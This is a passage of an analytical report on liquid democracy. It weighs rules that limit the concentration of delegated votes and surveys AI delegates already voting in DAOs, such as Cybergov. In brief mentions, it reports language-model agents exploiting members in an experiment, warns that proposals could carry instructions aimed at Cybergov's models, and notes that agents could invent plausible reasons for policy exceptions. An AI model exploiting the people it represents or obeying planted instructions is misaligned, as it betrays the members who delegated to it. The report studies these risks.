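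The finding that the Pirate Party's delegates used their power with restraint is the least safe one to apply to AI agents. Kling and colleagues attribute that restraint to careful choice of delegates, public votes and the risk of losing delegations immediately. In the experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the threat of losing members did not stop language-model agents from exploiting them, partly because replacements were easy to find.

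### AI agents that already vote

A few DAOs already have AI delegates. In 2025 the Web3 Foundation's programme gave voting power to Cybergov, a system in which three language models assess spending and other proposals put to Polkadot's voters. One model focuses on long-term growth, one on the health of the treasury and one on security. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, its developer, Karim, proposed that Cybergov vote yes or no only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstain.

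*Cybergov V0*, the developer's later account, describes how the system publishes the material behind each vote so that others can detect tampering. It also explains that the system uses three models because a majority will be right more often than a single model if each is right more than half the time and they err independently. The benefit shrinks if the models make the same mistakes, as similar models often do.

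Cybergov also reads text written by people who want its vote, so a proposal could contain instructions aimed at the models. Karim had not yet decided how to handle this when applying to the programme. The foundation announced in December 2025 that the programme would end after that group of delegates, according to Blockchain.News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* (2025).

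DeGov, a voting software company, says in *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* that its AI delegate is live in two DAOs, ENS and Lazy Summer Protocol. DeGov's platform always lists this agent first among delegates, which could bring it more support if position affects members' choices. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes several AI delegates for ENS, each with an openly stated bias, such as favouring public goods. They all run on Blockful's servers, so members who choose different delegates still depend on one operator.

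Other systems support this kind of delegation or are reported to use it. Realms, a voting platform on the Solana blockchain, publishes instructions for delegating to an agent's account. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes agents on the UOMI Network that vote for token holders under preset rules. None of these sources gives AI delegates' share of the votes, so they show that such delegates exist but not that they have much power.

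Simulations provide little evidence about how well AI delegates represent people. In *DAO-AI* (2025), an AI voter's decisions matched the actual results about 93% of the time. Matching the majority is different from representing a particular member, and if most proposals passed, a voter that always voted yes would also score highly.

AI voting may spread faster outside DAOs. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* notes that JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisers with an AI system for shareholder votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that no current DAO limits the share of voting power that AI agents can hold, so nothing yet prevents one agent from collecting a majority.

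## Rules that limit concentration and the evidence for them

Most proposals for limiting concentration come from research on voting. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* illustrates the worry about concentrated power with a case from the Pirate Party. *Der Spiegel* reported that one delegate's vote was "like a decree", although the delegate held no party office. Delegates with this much influence are attractive targets for bribes, and a few of them could settle a vote in private. Designers of agent software more often limit how far authority can be passed on.

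### Caps on a delegate's votes

The most direct rule is a cap on how many votes one delegate can cast. Suppose the ten-member association, in which e casts six votes, sets a cap of four. If the platform refuses new delegations once e reaches the cap, members who choose e later have to choose someone else. If it accepts the delegations but doesn't count votes above the cap, two votes are lost. It could also ask members to name several acceptable delegates and pick one for each member, so that every vote counts and nobody exceeds the cap.

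Picking a delegate for each member is difficult because votes move in groups. Member d passes on four votes, d's own and those of a, b and c. If the platform sends d's delegation to i instead of e, i has five votes and exceeds the cap. Dey, Maiti and Sharma prove in *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy* (2020) that deciding whether any set of choices keeps everyone within the cap is NP-complete, even with a cap of three votes. The problem is also NP-complete when only three members vote directly. It becomes easy if the platform can split a vote into fractions, but then a member may have several representatives, each holding part of the vote, and find it hard to hold any of them to account.

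These results cover the worst case. In the simulations for *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, ordinary optimisation software found the best choices for graphs as large as the biggest liquid democracy platforms of the time. If each member names only one delegate, the platform has no choices to make and only needs to count.

A more serious weakness is that members can evade the cap. When e has reached it, f can ask how e will vote and cast the same ballot. The record then shows two independent voters, although e has decided both votes. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* rejects caps for this reason and credits the argument to LiquidFeedback's developers. A cap could still weaken e a little, since f has to copy e's vote at every ballot, but the paper does not measure how many members would do so.

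An owner with several accounts can avoid a cap without any help from the members. If the cap is four votes per account, three accounts can hold 12. A club that knows its members can allow each of them one account, but a platform with anonymous accounts cannot detect that three delegates have one owner. AI agents make the cap easier to avoid because a company can create another delegate in seconds. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to each operator's total, so the platform would need to verify who runs every agent. Verification would still not detect two operators who had agreed to vote together.

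### Two acceptable delegates

*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* proposes asking members who delegate to name two people they trust. In the simplest version, the platform follows both chains to the members who will vote, and gives the vote to whichever has fewer votes so far. If g names e, who has six votes, and h, who has one, g's vote goes to h.

A second option helps limit concentration because large delegates gain votes just by being at the end of many chains. Suppose 10% of members' votes lead to e, the largest delegate. A new member who delegates to someone at random has a 10% chance of adding to e's total. With two random choices, e gets the vote only if both lead to e, a 1% chance.

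The paper proves how much difference this makes in a model where members join one at a time. Each new member delegates with probability d, choosing at random among earlier members without favouring popular ones. As the number of members, t, grows, these results hold with probability approaching 1:

- With one choice, the largest weight grows at least as fast as t^β, where β is a positive number that depends only on d.
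- With two choices, the largest weight is log₂(ln t) plus a term that stays bounded.

If half the members delegate and each names one person, the first member can expect about 113 votes in an association of 10,000 and about 1,130 in an association of a million. Over the same range, log₂(ln t) rises only from 3.2 to 3.8. The proof does not give the size of the bounded term, so the largest delegate may have more than four votes, but the largest delegate's vote count barely grows as the association gets bigger.

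In simulations with up to 5,000 members, letting delegators name two possible delegates still reduced concentration when members favoured delegates roughly in proportion to their popularity. Allowing a third name added little, and much of the benefit remained when only some delegators named two people. Choosing between the two names at random did not work, so the benefit comes from sending votes to the delegate who has fewer.

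The benefit disappeared when members favoured popular delegates much more strongly. In that simulation, 99% of delegators named the same person twice, almost always the largest delegate. The paper describes this as unrealistic, but there were no records of real members naming two delegates to check it against. A website that lists the most powerful delegates first, as Tally can, would push members towards the largest delegates, so a platform that adopts this rule should also show delegates in random order.

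The main drawback is that the platform gains power over who represents whom. To reduce suspicion, the paper suggests settling the delegations before anyone votes and letting dissatisfied members vote for themselves. It also advises against requiring members to name a second delegate, because they could get around this by naming a very popular one who is unlikely to receive the vote.

The rule also rewards owners who split their votes across accounts. An owner with 60 votes in one account would lose the next vote to a rival with 40, but would win it with three accounts of 20.

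### Ranked backup delegates

Members who prefer one delegate to another can rank them instead. A lower choice receives the vote if a higher one abstains or leads into a cycle. Ranking is mainly meant to prevent votes from being lost, but it also affects concentration, because the platform needs a rule for choosing between chains.

Suppose U's vote could follow any of three chains:

- U's first choice delegates to their own first choice, who delegates to their first choice, who delegates to their fourth choice, who votes.
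- U's second choice delegates to their own first choice, who votes.
- U's fifth choice votes directly.

A depth-first rule takes the first chain, because it starts with U's first choice. A breadth-first rule takes the shortest chain, which gives the vote to U's fifth choice. The MinSum rule adds up the ranks along each chain, which gives 7, 3 and 5, and takes the chain with the lowest total, which goes through U's second choice.

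*Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) compared six rules on 1,000 simulated associations of 1,000 members each, about a fifth of whom voted directly. The table gives averages across the simulations.

| Rule | What it prefers | Average chain length | Lowest-ranked choice used | Largest delegate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | the shortest chain | 1.4 | 10.0 | 2% |
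| MinSum | the lowest total of ranks on a chain | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Leximax | the chain whose worst rank is best | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5% |
| Diffusion | chains built outwards from voters, best ranks first | 3.2 | 2.3 | 5% |
| BordaBranching | the lowest total of ranks across all members | 4.5 | 2.7 | 8% |
| Depth-first | the highest-ranked choice at each step | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7% |

Rules that favour short chains spread votes more widely, but sometimes use choices far down a member's list. MinSum looks like a good compromise, since it matches the breadth-first rule on concentration and rarely uses such low choices. However, the researchers generated the rankings artificially from links between members, and knew of no real data on ranked delegation. On a much larger network taken from Facebook, every rule kept the largest share at about 1% or less.

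The rules also differ in how they respond to copied ballots. Suppose x ranks U first and w second, U delegates to c, and w votes directly. The breadth-first rule gives x's vote to w, who is one step away, while c is two steps away. If U instead copies c's ballot and votes directly, U is also one step away, so x's vote goes to U, x's first choice. The side that c supports gains a vote because U stopped using the official delegation.

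Brill and colleagues prove that MinSum, Leximax and Diffusion can also change the combined weight of U and c when U copies c's ballot. The depth-first rule and BordaBranching (with suitable tie-breaking) avoid this problem, but they produced the most concentrated power in the simulations. A platform therefore has to choose between spreading votes widely and removing this incentive to delegate off the record.

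### Discounts for votes that travel far

Another proposal, viscous democracy, reduces a vote's weight with each delegation. A direct vote counts as 1, and a vote delegated k times counts as α^k, where α is between 0 and 1.

If α is 0.5, e's six votes in the ten-member association shrink to 2.75. This equals e's expected voting weight at p = 0.5, but the reduction applies in every ballot, whether or not anyone else votes directly. Since h now casts 1.5 votes and i and j cast one each, e's share falls from 60% to 44%, which is no longer a majority.

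In *Optimizing Viscous Democracy*, Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon tested whether discounts help groups find a correct answer. They ran simulations with 100 voters on random networks, and others on real social networks. When voters were right less than half the time on average, no discount usually worked best. When voters were more accurate, the best α was often between 0 and 0.5, and discounts improved accuracy by as much as 10% to 20%.

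In one of their examples, a delegate who is right 90% of the time has enough votes to decide alone, while two others are each right 80% of the time. A discount that lets any two of the three form a majority raises the group's accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. But if the other two were each right only 40% of the time, the same discount would lower it to 59.2%. A platform would therefore need some idea of its members' accuracy before choosing α.

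Discounts make votes unequal. In the association, a's vote counts for a quarter as much as i's. Armstrong and colleagues accept that this may rule out discounts where equality matters, and recommend them for tasks such as group predictions. Voters can also avoid discounts easily. If a, b, c, d and f all voted directly and copied e's ballot, their votes would count in full, and e would control six of the 9.5 votes cast, or 63%.

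### Hiding delegates' popularity

If members choose delegates because others have chosen them, a platform could hide the totals until voting ends. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* proposes a system in which members encrypt their choices and post them to a public record. A committee holds pieces of the keys and releases them at a set time. Nobody can read the choices earlier unless enough committee members cooperate. Once the choices are public, anyone can check the count.

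A simulation of the effect used data from 222 people who had voted in a participatory budgeting election in Aarau, Switzerland, and answered a survey. In the simulation, the half with the lowest scores for political expertise delegated to the highest-scoring tenth, and tended to pick people of similar age, district and politics. When delegation totals were visible, a delegate with c delegations was also (1 + c)^h times as likely to receive the next one, where h is the strength of herding.

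The largest delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when delegation totals were hidden, and 64% when totals were visible and herding was strong (h = 1.5). In a separate model where delegates could also delegate, power was as concentrated as it would be among about ten equal delegates when totals were hidden, but nearly all of it went to one person when totals were visible.

These numbers depend heavily on h, which the researchers assumed. At h = 1.5, a delegate with nine delegations is about 32 times as likely to be the next choice as an otherwise identical delegate with none. At h = 0.3, the paper's default, the delegate is only twice as likely. Estimates from other online networks range from 0 to 1.5, but the researchers found none for delegation. The simulation also assumes that hiding totals removes herding completely, although delegates could still campaign and claim to be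 popular.

Hiding totals also reduced the damage when popular delegates failed to vote. The paper notes that delegates in 18 DAOs voted on only about a third of proposals on average. When the 30% of delegates with the most delegations failed to vote, the uncounted votes of members who had named only one delegate made up 30.2% of all votes with hidden totals and 50.6% with strong herding. When every delegator also supplied a fallback ballot of their own, the loss was about 3% in both cases. Fallback ballots therefore protected votes better than hiding totals did, but they require members to study the issues they wanted to delegate.

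Secrecy removes useful information too. Nobody can see that one delegate is about to receive a majority, so members cannot withdraw their delegations in response before the vote. Delegates do not know how many votes they hold, so they cannot decide to use their power sparingly, the way the Pirate Party's delegates seem to have done. The protection also ends when the choices become public. Someone who threatened a member can then check whether the member obeyed, and everyone can see who is popular before the next vote.

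This approach does not suit permissions in a firm. A bank has to check D's authority before it pays, and U needs to know that C has collected two powerful rights before C uses them. A firm could still hide an agent's popularity from agents choosing a delegate, while showing its auditors the full graph.

### Limits on further delegation by AI agents

A firm can forbid an agent to delegate, or limit how many more times its authority can be passed on. (This differs from a hop limit, which stops a task from circulating forever.) Shorter chains give U's instructions fewer chances to go wrong and leave fewer grants to find when U withdraws authority. But a depth limit does not control how much authority reaches one agent. Under a limit of one further delegation, C could still have collected rights from both A and B, since each chain from U to C contains only one. U could have prevented this by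 forbidding A and B to delegate.

In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp (2026) argues that such limits often make systems less secure. Karp, a member of the Decentralized Identity Foundation's working group on AI agents, bases the argument on years of consulting.

Karp's first objection is that the giver has to guess how the receiver works. A limit of three steps may suit every supplier at first, then stop one from working when it adds a security check that needs a fourth step. A list of approved delegates can fail in the same way when a supplier reorganises.

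The second objection is that a ban prevents people from granting less authority than they hold. Suppose D can read bank statements and make payments, but has reached the depth limit. D wants the statements summarised by a program it does not fully trust. The safe solution is to give the program permission only to read, but the limit forbids this. D may instead share its own credentials, as Bucci also predicts, and the program could then make payments in D's name.

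Karp argues that preventing D from sharing its credentials does not solve the problem, because D can still make requests on the program's behalf. Karp would replace the ban with a request not to delegate, or to do so only under a stated policy. Anyone who needs an exception would give a reason, which the system would record. The firm would learn from frequent exceptions where its policy needs to change.

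NIST's finding that people overshare credentials with their agents gives Karp's prediction some indirect support. It does not show that a ban on delegation was the cause, since people may share credentials for convenience. A better test would be to give similar teams the same work, allow only some of them to delegate, and count how often each team shares credentials.

Making requests for someone else is also less harmful than sharing credentials. If the program has to ask D for each bank statement, D can refuse unusual requests, and D's operator remains responsible for what D does. A firm may want this arrangement for payments. But D provides little protection if it forwards every request unchecked.

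Recording delegations and narrowing the rights they pass on addresses much of the concern behind depth limits. The program would receive only the right to read, and U could see that the program had that right. But C could still combine narrow rights from A and B, such as adding suppliers and approving invoices, so the firm must also check which rights a new grant would combine, or require a second party for payments.

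Karp's alternative relies on people wanting to follow the policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs. An AI agent might write a plausible reason for every exception, and recording the exception does not recover money already paid. A firm could therefore allow recorded exceptions for reading files, but require U's approval before anyone new can make payments. This is consistent with Karp's advice to avoid unconditional bans. The firm could also count only the steps that pass authority to another company, so that a supplier could add an internal check without exceeding the limit.

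### Influence that leaves no delegation

All these rules use the recorded graph, so they cannot distinguish between situations that produce the same graph. Suppose all ten members of the association vote directly. They might decide independently, or five of them might copy e. Neither graph contains any delegations, so both satisfy every cap and depth limit, but in the second case e decides six votes. Similarly, a limit on the ten purchasing agents' authority would not affect the price-comparison service that determines most of what they buy.

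Evidence of such influence may appear in past votes or in the sources that agents consult, and it can justify an investigation. But automatically taking votes away from people who often agree would punish many who have done nothing wrong.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Kind of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on votes | One delegate holds too many votes | Proofs about the difficulty of meeting a cap | Encourages copied ballots and extra accounts |
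| Two acceptable delegates | Large delegates keep growing | Proof for unbiased choices, and simulations | The platform chooses who represents each member |
| Ranked backups | Votes are lost when a delegate abstains or a chain forms a cycle | Proofs, and simulations with artificial rankings | Wider distribution can mean less-preferred delegates and a reward for copying |
| Distance discount | Long chains give one delegate too much weight | Simulations of group accuracy | Votes no longer count equally |
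| Hidden popularity | Members follow the crowd | Simulations with assumed herding | Nobody can detect concentration before the vote |
| Ban or depth limit for agents | Authority travels too far from the principal | Practical arguments | Can block safer, narrower grants |
| Recorded, narrowed delegation with exceptions | People work around bans | Karp's consulting experience, and tests of narrowing | One agent can still combine several narrow rights |
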